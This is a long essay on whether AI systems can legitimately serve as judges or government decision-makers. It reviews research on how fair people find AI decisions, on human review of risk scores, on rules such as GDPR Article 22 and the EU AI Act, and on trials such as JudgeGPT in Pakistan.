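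Several things can make up for a jury not giving reasons. The trial is public, so anyone can hear the same evidence as the jurors. The judge tells them in open court what they have to decide. An appeal court can review those instructions and, to some extent, the strength of the evidence. And because officials draw the jurors by lot, neither side can fill the jury with its friends or try to influence the jurors months before the trial.

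A machine court could copy much of this. It could hold its hearings in public, give the model only the transcript, and publish the model's instructions word for word. An appeal might even work better than it does with a jury. The defence could run the case again without one doubtful witness and see whether the verdict changed, which is impossible with a jury that has been discharged.

Selection by lot is much harder to copy. A court could draw one model at random from ten, but models share many of their errors, and everyone would know long before the trial which companies had built them. The lot also limits how much power any juror gets. Twelve jurors decide one defendant's case without giving reasons, perhaps over a week or two, and then go back to work. A model could do the same in every criminal case in the country for years, so it makes sense to ask more of it.

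Jurors are deliberately immune from punishment for their verdicts, because a juror who feared prison for a wrong verdict would think about her own safety instead of the evidence. Judges have similar protection, and a litigant generally can't sue a judge for getting the law wrong. Courts therefore rely on other people being able to correct a decision rather than on punishing whoever made it, and a machine's decision can be corrected too.

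### Decisions that must stay with people

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, think this is not enough for the most serious public decisions. They describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that governments must not hand to machines, however capable the machines become. A decision belongs to this core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Examples include decisions about bail, welfare and child protection. They say a person must take part in making these decisions, and that reviewing the machine's output afterwards doesn't count.

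They add a second version for decisions that matter only in bulk. Taking down one social media post rarely threatens anyone's rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a country is able to discuss. For these decisions, they want an institution that watches the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, instead of requiring a person in each decision.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain choices because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave that question open and instead distinguish being answerable from being accountable. Engineers can make a system answerable by keeping logs and letting auditors inspect it. Accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule. On this view, a machine can't bear responsibility however good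 its decisions are. Better decisions may even make matters worse, since officials find it harder to disagree with a machine that is nearly always right.

Engin and colleagues argue that people who write the rules a machine follows have not made its decisions in cases the rules do not settle. A park's ban on vehicles, for example, does not settle whether to admit an ambulance. If a machine decides whether to let it in, nobody who wrote the ban has made that decision. Engin and colleagues also reject having a second AI check the first, because this makes the chain of responsibility longer without ever reaching a person.

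This is a good answer for the ambulance, but it fits only one of their four kinds of decision, the kind that needs moral judgement. A speeding fine is coercive, but the legislature foresaw any question raised by a driver doing 36 miles an hour in a 30 zone. In cases like that, the people who wrote the rule do seem to have decided the matter in advance. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt as a warning, because the department gradually removed human checks on the notices. A clerk who checked payslips would certainly have helped, but one with orders to divide by 26 would have produced the same unlawful debt.

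Juries also pose a difficulty for the theory. Jurors are fully present in the act of deciding, but after an acquittal nobody can punish, remove or (with narrow exceptions) overrule them. Engin and colleagues could reply that jurors still hold their power from the public, and that only people can receive such power, because authorisation is "structurally a human relationship". But they do little to argue that only people can receive it, which is the point in dispute.

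Their account of older governments suggests a way round the problem. A minister used to answer to parliament for every decision made under her authority, though she saw hardly any of them, and she could answer for a machine's decisions in the same way. If the law required her to resign when the machine's error rate passed a published limit, somebody would bear the consequences. But she couldn't supply the missing judgement about the ambulance. That leaves a smaller core than Engin and colleagues propose, consisting of serious decisions that the rules don't settle.

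### How legislatures already delegate

Legislatures have long handed power to bodies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what the way American law controls government agencies could teach people who want AI systems to help regulate AI. He thinks the problems are similar, because an agency may understand its subject better than Congress does and may also drift from the job Congress gave it.

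American law sets conditions on delegating power to agencies. Congress must state an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Before making a new rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. It must give its true reasons, not ones its lawyers thought of afterwards. Judges who can't tell whether the agency's science is right can still check that it considered all the evidence.

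This approach counts against a blanket ban on delegating coercive power. Agencies fine companies and cut off people's benefits every day, and the law sets conditions on how they do it. Engin and colleagues could point out that an agency is made up of people who can be dismissed. That difference is a reason to name a person who answers for the machine, but it doesn't show that this person must make each decision.

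The same conditions would have caught Robodebt's error early. If the department had published its formula for comment, someone who worked irregular hours would soon have noticed the problem. A duty to give true reasons would have required the department to say in each letter that the debt was estimated from an average. But these conditions only work if somebody enforces them, and officials misled both another department and the Ombudsman.

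A legislature could set an intelligible principle for a language model, and the public could comment on its instructions and test results. It is harder to find out the model's true reasons for a decision. Caputo hopes that researchers who monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings may eventually learn more about why it decides as it does than anyone can learn about an official. He would still often have a person make the final decision. For example, an AI could do the research needed to set a safety threshold for other AI systems, and an accountable human could accept or reject its proposal. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and none of his examples involves a court.

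### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella then addressed parliament by video, appearing as a woman in traditional dress, while opposition members protested. Its practical work in 2025 was mostly as an assistant on the government's website, where it began helping people find services and obtain official documents in January. By the time it was appointed, the government credited it with helping to issue about 36,600 documents.

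Diella changed less in law than the title "virtual minister" suggests. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a company that lost a tender unfairly would still have a politician to blame. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Using a program doesn't prevent the people who choose its criteria and enter the bids from taking bribes.

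### When a company owns the judge

To protect judges from pressure, most democracies don't let the government cut a judge's pay or dismiss her because it dislikes a verdict. But a company that owned a court's model could change it overnight, raise the price or withdraw it. Suppose a novelist sues the developer for copying her books. Nobody may be a judge in their own case, so the court would have to use another company's model, and that company would probably also want the developer to win.

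The owner could change how the model decides cases without meaning to. An update meant to make the model more polite might also make it give more weight to police testimony. Two defendants with the same evidence against them, one tried before the update and the other after, would then be judged by different versions of the model without knowing it.

American courts have already accepted some secrecy of this kind. Winter notes that the developer of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, keeps its formula a trade secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider the score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who could not inspect the formula. Lazar objects more generally that contractors who turn laws into software often end up adapting those laws without authorisation.

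Companies can borrow some practices from courts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals about deleted posts and publishes its reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* grants that such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they don't justify the company's power to make those decisions.

Public ownership would bring its own danger, because the state is a party to every criminal case. Winter also expects a machine court to have less democratic standing than human judges, so legislators would feel free to keep reducing its discretion. When it gave an unpopular ruling, voters would blame the legislature, which would tighten the rules again. The court might eventually be unable to protect a minority against the majority, though Winter admits that this outcome is uncertain.

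A court could guard against some of this pressure by running its own copy of one fixed version of the model. The independent body that would keep a ministry from rewriting the instructions could also test the developer's updates on old cases before accepting them. This would protect against interference once the court had the model, but not against choices the developer made during training. The court could test for those choices but probably couldn't undo them.

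## Do people accept machine decisions as fair?

Courts and agencies depend on people's cooperation, however carefully they choose and test their software. Witnesses have to come forward, and most losing parties have to pay without being forced to. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and questioned about half of them again a year later. People who thought these authorities acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate reported breaking the law less often. Later research suggests that people care about hearing reasons and about having a chance to put their side, even when doing so has little effect on the result.

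If people think machine judges are unfair, they may obey them less. But people's opinions don't prove whether a machine court is legitimate, because people can be wrong about a court. For example, a town might respect a judge because it doesn't know he takes bribes.

### The gap between human and AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured how much less fair a procedure seems when an algorithm replaces the judge. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, each of whom read one of three stories about a 25-year-old man. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on its lens. In the second, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is waiting to be sentenced for manslaughter because he waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she had a fatal heart attack.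 He loses in every story, and is refused the refund, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence.

The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Average fairness rating | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
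|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all three stories, the gap was 0.47 points. It was widest for the prison sentence, but the differences between the stories could be due to chance. Participants thought an algorithm sending John to prison for the longest possible time was fairer than a human refusing him a refund. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which was how the camera dispute was decided.

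A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, and its 5,086 participants rated a human judge 0.58 points fairer than an algorithm. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points, and a decision that people could follow raised them by 0.30. Neither increase clearly differed between human and algorithm. Together the two increases about equal the gap, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

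A hearing and a decision people can follow raise the perceived fairness of human and machine judges equally, so when both offer them, people still see the human as fairer. Adding a hearing to a machine procedure would help most where the present human procedure is poor, for example where an official decides from a file without hearing from the applicant.

Participants also estimated how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to speak. The researchers calculated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, beliefs about understanding for 12 per cent, and beliefs about the opportunity to speak for only 2 per cent. This suggests that people mainly doubted the algorithm's competence, despite what the story told them, so good evidence of accuracy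 might narrow the gap. But the calculation depends on strong assumptions. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a machine judge may give it low marks on every question.

In these stories, the decisions people could follow were made with a flowchart. A flowchart is more like a fixed-rule program than a language model, which can more easily write reasons for each case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving sufficiently individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between them. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), describes an experiment with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision. But individual reasons can be false, and false ones might make a decision seem just as fair.

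### When a human keeps the final say

Courts are more likely to let a judge consult an algorithm than to replace the judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, using decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the gap disappeared, even if the human barely checked it. An earlier version of the study, summarised by ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, compared brief reviews with thorough ones and found that even a brief review closed the gap fully.

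In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 264 people, though a sample of that size could miss a modest difference between human and hybrid decisions.

In other settings, people may be more sensitive to how much of the work a human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked about predicting crime for the police, admitting students to schools and matching refugees with towns. Participants gave the highest ratings when a human always did a separate analysis alongside the computer's, and the lowest when the computer decided alone. They gave similar ratings to a human who did all the work and one who usually relied on the computer.

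In a large American experiment reported in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) gave 1,800 people stories about bail and sentencing. Participants generally regarded judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. This doesn't fit so well with the other findings, but the difference may come from the question participants were asked, since someone can think a procedure is fair and still think less of a judge who needs help with it.

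### People who expect worse from a human

In Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's experiment, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. In the earlier version of the 2026 study, the gap between human and AI courts was also smaller among Black participants than among White ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2024 American study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

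A likely explanation is that people compare the machine with the judge they expect to get. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of Black adults said that courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. A 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, also fits this explanation. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black members.

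Distrust of courts could also explain why the human reviewer in the 2026 study only partly closed the gap among Black liberals, since a judge's review is less reassuring to people who don't trust the judge. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic Americans also report low trust in courts, and Hispanic participants in Fine and colleagues' experiment were less favourable to AI than Black participants were.

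People may also prefer a machine when they are the ones who lose. *For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six workplace experiments with 2,794 people. Participants who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer if it came from AI, largely because they saw AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened the effect. John Smith also lost every time, yet the people who read about him favoured the human judge. But they were judging a stranger's loss, and the setting was a court or arbitration rather than a workplace, where a manager's refusal can feel more personal than a program's.

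Another experiment used real money, though only a few euros. Four players each received 200 points and decided how many to pay into a common project. The group did best if everyone paid in everything, but each player earned more by holding points back. Anyone who held points back faced a fine, and chose whether a computer or a fifth participant would impose it. In one version, a player who had paid in 100 points, for example, faced a fine of either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human could choose.

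Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the size of the fine was uncertain and they had held back a lot. Perhaps they feared that a human would want to make an example of them. They thought fines from either source were about equally fair, except that the milder fine seemed fairer when a human chose it than when the computer did. People apparently give credit for leniency to someone who could have been harsher. The computer was only following a table or tossing a coin, so the rule-breakers' choices show little about whether they would trust an AI system to weigh evidence.

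### Kenya and Japan

Most of these participants were American. Brian Flanagan and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,246 people in Kenya, whose courts have been willing to try new technology. *Kenya Survey*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes one of their four stories. In it, the government makes it an offence to ride a bodaboda, a bicycle or motorcycle taxi, in a shopping mall, to protect shoppers from injury. Martin rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court then convicts or acquits him after relying on legal research by either a person or "a special computer program".

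Respondents rated the legitimacy of the decision on a five-point scale. Overall, who or what had done the research didn't affect their ratings, apart from a small bias against the program in a story about sleeping in a station. A court made the decision in every version, so the result fits the experiments in which a human keeps the final say. It doesn't show that Kenyans would accept a chatbot as the judge. Some respondents may also have imagined the "special computer program" as little more than a search engine.

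Acceptance also seems to depend on the kind of dispute. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable AI would be as the judge in 46 disputes. People strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI in disputes about institutions and procedures, though they still preferred a human in most of them. A second study with 596 people found the same division between the two kinds of dispute. It also found that changing how emotional or typical a dispute was changed people's answers.

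Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found no clear difference between their three settings, but none of their stories involved a divorce or a quarrel between neighbours. In the second Japanese study, people's expectations of AI were the best predictor of acceptance. These expectations accounted for about a quarter of the variation in acceptance and could change quickly.

### Better service and less control

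For government agencies, the results depend on what researchers ask. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short texts, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described how people do the work now, and others AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. A third kind added a paragraph about one of three risks: the state might become unable to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

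The text about benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But it also increased people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text also mentioned a risk, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level in the human version. After reading the human version, 45 per cent of people felt a lack of control, compared with 82 per cent after the version about dependence on AI. About two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

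Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success". An agency adopts AI because it works, people welcome the faster service, and the agency expands its use of AI. The public then notices that staff can no longer do the job themselves or correct the system, and trust falls.

The experiment supports the first half of that story better than the second. Participants read a paragraph about the danger of an agency becoming dependent and then answered questions about it, rather than watching it happen over several years. The experiment also didn't include a human bureaucracy with the same faults for comparison. People might have reacted just as badly to officials whose decisions nobody could challenge, and applicants for South Africa's R370 grant would have good reason to. Some of the gain in trust may also have come from the promise of better service rather than from AI.

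### Stories and real defendants

The gap between human and AI judges is well established, but it is small compared with the differences between people. In the larger bail experiment, the kind of judge and whether there was a hearing together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. About a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall whether John had a hearing, so the measured effect of a hearing was probably smaller than it would be for someone who had sat through one.

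A person reading about John's bail also has nothing at stake and little reason to think about the decision for long. Someone who spends four months in jail because of it might care much more about who decided, or might care only about getting out. These experiments didn't measure whether anyone obeyed a machine's ruling. The claim that a fairness gap would reduce compliance combines their results with research on human police and courts, which relies heavily on what people say about their own behaviour.

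The form of the question also matters. In a 2018 Pew survey described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 56 per cent of Americans called it unacceptable to use an automated risk score for people up for parole, and 42 per cent called it acceptable. But in the 2026 experiments, people saw a judge who consulted an algorithm as no less fair than one who did not. A direct question is about the technology, whereas a short story about a court may lead people to think mostly about the case.

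Attitudes may soften with time. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that people were uneasy about life insurance and in vitro fertilisation at first but grew used to them. He also expects that cheap, fast rulings would win over many people who can't afford a lawyer now. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data before ChatGPT existed, but the 2026 studies still found a gap, so a few years of chatbot use have not removed it. Familiarity could also make people more suspicious, as Choi and Chao's reminders about bias did. Many Australians probably trusted government computers' calculations less after Robodebt.

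Arbitration could provide better evidence. Researchers could count how many parties choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, how many losers pay on time and how many parties choose it again. But the results would come from companies that volunteered, and a criminal defendant can't volunteer in the same way.

### If the gap disappeared

If surveys show by 2036 that people consider AI judges just as fair as human ones, that would answer the worry that people will disobey a machine court or refuse to give evidence to it. It would do less to answer the moral objections that a model can't be tried for theft and that a company might own it. Nor would it automatically satisfy Estlund's test, which requires that no reasonable point of view could reject the procedure, because a survey majority doesn't override a minority's good objection.

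Participants in the 2026 experiments were satisfied by a human reviewer who hardly looked at the case, so public acceptance does not prove that a process is fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A ministry could employ one official to approve 500 decisions a day and get much of the public approval it would get from careful review. Ratings like these would barely reflect how well the people with the final say check the machine.

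A lasting gap in perceived fairness would not prove that machine courts are illegitimate. If people reject an accurate system because they wrongly believe it makes more mistakes than judges do, publishing its record is a better response than abandoning it. But until they are persuaded, their opposition matters, because citizens are entitled to a say in what kind of courts they have. Volokh, who is sympathetic to AI judges, accepts that public rejection may be reason enough not to use them.

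Acceptance could make a bad system harder to correct. In Choi and Chao's experiments, people who thought AI was fairer were more willing to accept a decision that went against them. An applicant who believes that a program has no grudge against her may conclude that its refusal is right and never appeal.

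## Does a human with the final say keep a decision human?

In the 2026 experiments on court decisions, people saw an algorithm as no less fair than a judge once a human had the final say, even if that person hardly looked at the case. Most laws and court rules on AI likewise let a machine score, search or draft but require a person to decide. This keeps the decision human only if the person would sometimes decide differently from the machine, and for good reasons.

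### What the rules require

The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has restricted decisions by machine alone since 2018. Its Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Organisations may make such decisions only if the person agrees, a contract makes them necessary, or a law allows them and protects the person's rights. The last exception matters most for public agencies, because a parliament can use it to authorise a fully automated benefits system. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

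The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder to use the word "solely" as a loophole, for example by paying a clerk to sign every refusal that a bank's computer recommends. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court disagreed. Because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, the score itself counted as an automated decision, even if people at the bank took part, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The test, according to National Law Review, is whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

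After this ruling, a signature alone is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Applying either test requires knowing how often staff depart from the machine's answer, which agencies seldom publish.

Article 22 may become weaker. The European Commission has proposed to make automated decisions easier and move away from the general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which opposes the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance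 but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position. The existing article therefore still applies.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it helps judges research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. Software that only schedules hearings is exempt. The Act's preamble says AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output.

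Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time.

In India, the High Court of Kerala was stricter. In July 2025 it told district judges never to use AI tools to reach a finding, order or judgment, and to keep a record of any other use. In interim guidance the same month, the office that administers the American federal courts cautioned judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and told them to verify whatever an AI tool produces.

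That October two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted issuing orders with serious errors after staff members used AI tools. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Each judge formally had the final say, but the lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, criticised a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI on parts of a case about Texas election law. Judge Edith Jones wrote in a footnote that the public must not think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). She conceded that she didn't know whether he had used AI in the case before her, but she attached the footnote to a sentence about "shoddy hypothetical analysis" (eDiscovery Today, *David Horrigan Highlights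 the Erroneous*, 2026). A reader could easily blame AI for that analysis even if the judge hadn't used it. Her remark is about how judges appear to the public, and it gives little help to a judge who wants to know how much AI use is too much.

Arbitration is different because it rests on the parties' agreement. Two companies that choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for a construction dispute also get a human reviewer, but they could in principle agree to do without one. Some countries would not recognise an award made that way. French law on domestic arbitration, for example, allows only a natural person to be an arbitrator. People who agree to arbitration have also not necessarily agreed to the use of AI. John LaPaglia had consented to a human arbitrator in his dispute with the games company Valve. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set aside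 the award, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on AI to write it.

Outside arbitration, nearly all of these rules rely on human reviewers to notice when a machine's answer is wrong.

### Two ways for a reviewer to fail

A person reviewing a program's decisions can defer to it too readily. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they had little time and feared trouble with their supervisors. The government scrapped the system in 2019.

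If reviewers rarely change a program's answers, they may be careless, or the program may nearly always be right. To find out which, researchers have to show reviewers some answers that the researchers know are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see the original images and were free to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent.

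A reviewer can also disagree in the wrong cases. Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an official overrides it in 100 cases that he picks on a hunch no better than chance. He changes about 90 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects about 10 mistakes, so the combined result is right in only about 820 cases. The number of overrides equals the number of mistakes the program made, so an inspector who looked only at that number would think the official was doing well.

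Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. If a judge sets aside high risk scores only for defendants who remind him of his son, the court treats defendants inconsistently, even if the scoring is consistent.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks these failures undermine the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency that would hesitate to let a flawed program decide alone feels safe adopting it once a person has to approve each result. The program is still flawed, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the result.

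Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed kind of review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. This would catch a scheme like Robodebt, where the rule itself was unlawful.

His argument is weaker against having a reviewer once a system is in use. A tired clerk can still notice that the program has confused two people with the same name. Agencies have rarely had to show that officials working without a machine made good decisions, so it would be odd to demand near-perfect review before allowing any change. It makes more sense to ask whether the person and machine together do better than whatever the agency did before. Researchers studying courts have mostly tried to do this with risk scores.

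### What risk scores achieve on paper

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, because a judge can ignore even a very accurate score.

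Most of the scores in use are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use for bail, adds up points for nine factors. Researchers can test such a score by pairing released defendants who went on to offend with ones who didn't, and counting how often the score ranks the one who offended as riskier. In studies of six American pretrial tools, the figure ranged from 64 to 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. So the scores are informative, but they often rank people wrongly.

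Comparing a score with a judge is harder, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Researchers could assume that the jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. But the judge may have jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, which the score doesn't take into account. He would then be more dangerous than a released man with the same score, and the assumption would make releasing him look safer than it is.

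Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this for New York, using the fact that defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 released, as with the strict judge. Researchers know what all 80 did, because the lenient judge had in fact released them. If fewer of them missed court or were arrested again than in the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

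This work produced the large simulated gains that Winter cites, in either less crime or fewer people in jail. It also showed that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and jail low-risk ones accused of something serious. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Even a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it followed their usual practice without their day-to-day variation.

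These gains came from a machine-learning model that no court was using. Another team, led by Eli Ben-Michael, compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with judges' own decisions and found that the recommendations contained more mistakes and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. A court that adopted a score because of the New York simulation could therefore get one that was less accurate than its judges.

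### What changed when judges saw the scores

The strongest test was the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment before deciding on bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. But across 1,891 cases, they made both kinds of mistake, being too harsh and being too lenient, about as often as judges who didn't see it. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

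The trial could have missed a modest effect. About 30 per cent of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers were counting, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly four percentage points either way. The 70 per cent figure is also a poor measure of the recommendation's influence, because judges might have made the same decision in nearly as many cases without seeing it.

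Together, the trial and Ben-Michael's comparison are somewhat reassuring about human review. The tool's recommendations were worse than the judges' decisions, but giving them to judges did no detectable harm, apparently because the judges ignored enough of the bad advice. The tool also brought the county no measurable benefit.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes, to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges relied on the score less over time.

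This was partly because judges were lenient with young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raised their risk scores, while the judges treated it as a reason for mercy. Those overrides were mistakes if only reoffending matters, but many people would call them good sentencing, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Other overrides are harder to defend. Black offenders received longer sentences than their scores alone would predict, which suggests that some judges brought back a prejudice that the score might have reduced.

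Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions by 62 judges to see whether overriding an algorithm made the decisions more accurate. For most judges it did not, and an early version of the paper reported that about 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. All the judges had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked, but the few who did better seem to have known which parts of it mattered. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases involved aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse often jailed people because they lived in another state, although this hardly predicted whether a defendant would misbehave. With so few judges, the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

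Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence doesn't show judges relying on them too much. Almost the opposite happened in the Polish job centres. The reviewers' positions may explain the difference. An American judge meets the defendant, has usually decided hundreds of similar cases, and can't easily be disciplined for disagreeing with a score, while the job centre clerks had a supervisor and a queue of people waiting.

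Judges may also find a language model's draft harder to reject than a score. A judge given a score of 4 still has to decide what to do and explain why. If the model provides a finished draft with reasons, the judge only has to sign it, and disagreeing takes extra work.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of a language model in court took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, around half of the country's total, to three groups.

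| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra prompts per judge, against the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work, and check its answers | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – |

The training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. Judges who had learned about JudgeGPT also asked it more often to improve or summarise a text and less often to answer open legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent something and the judge has more to check.

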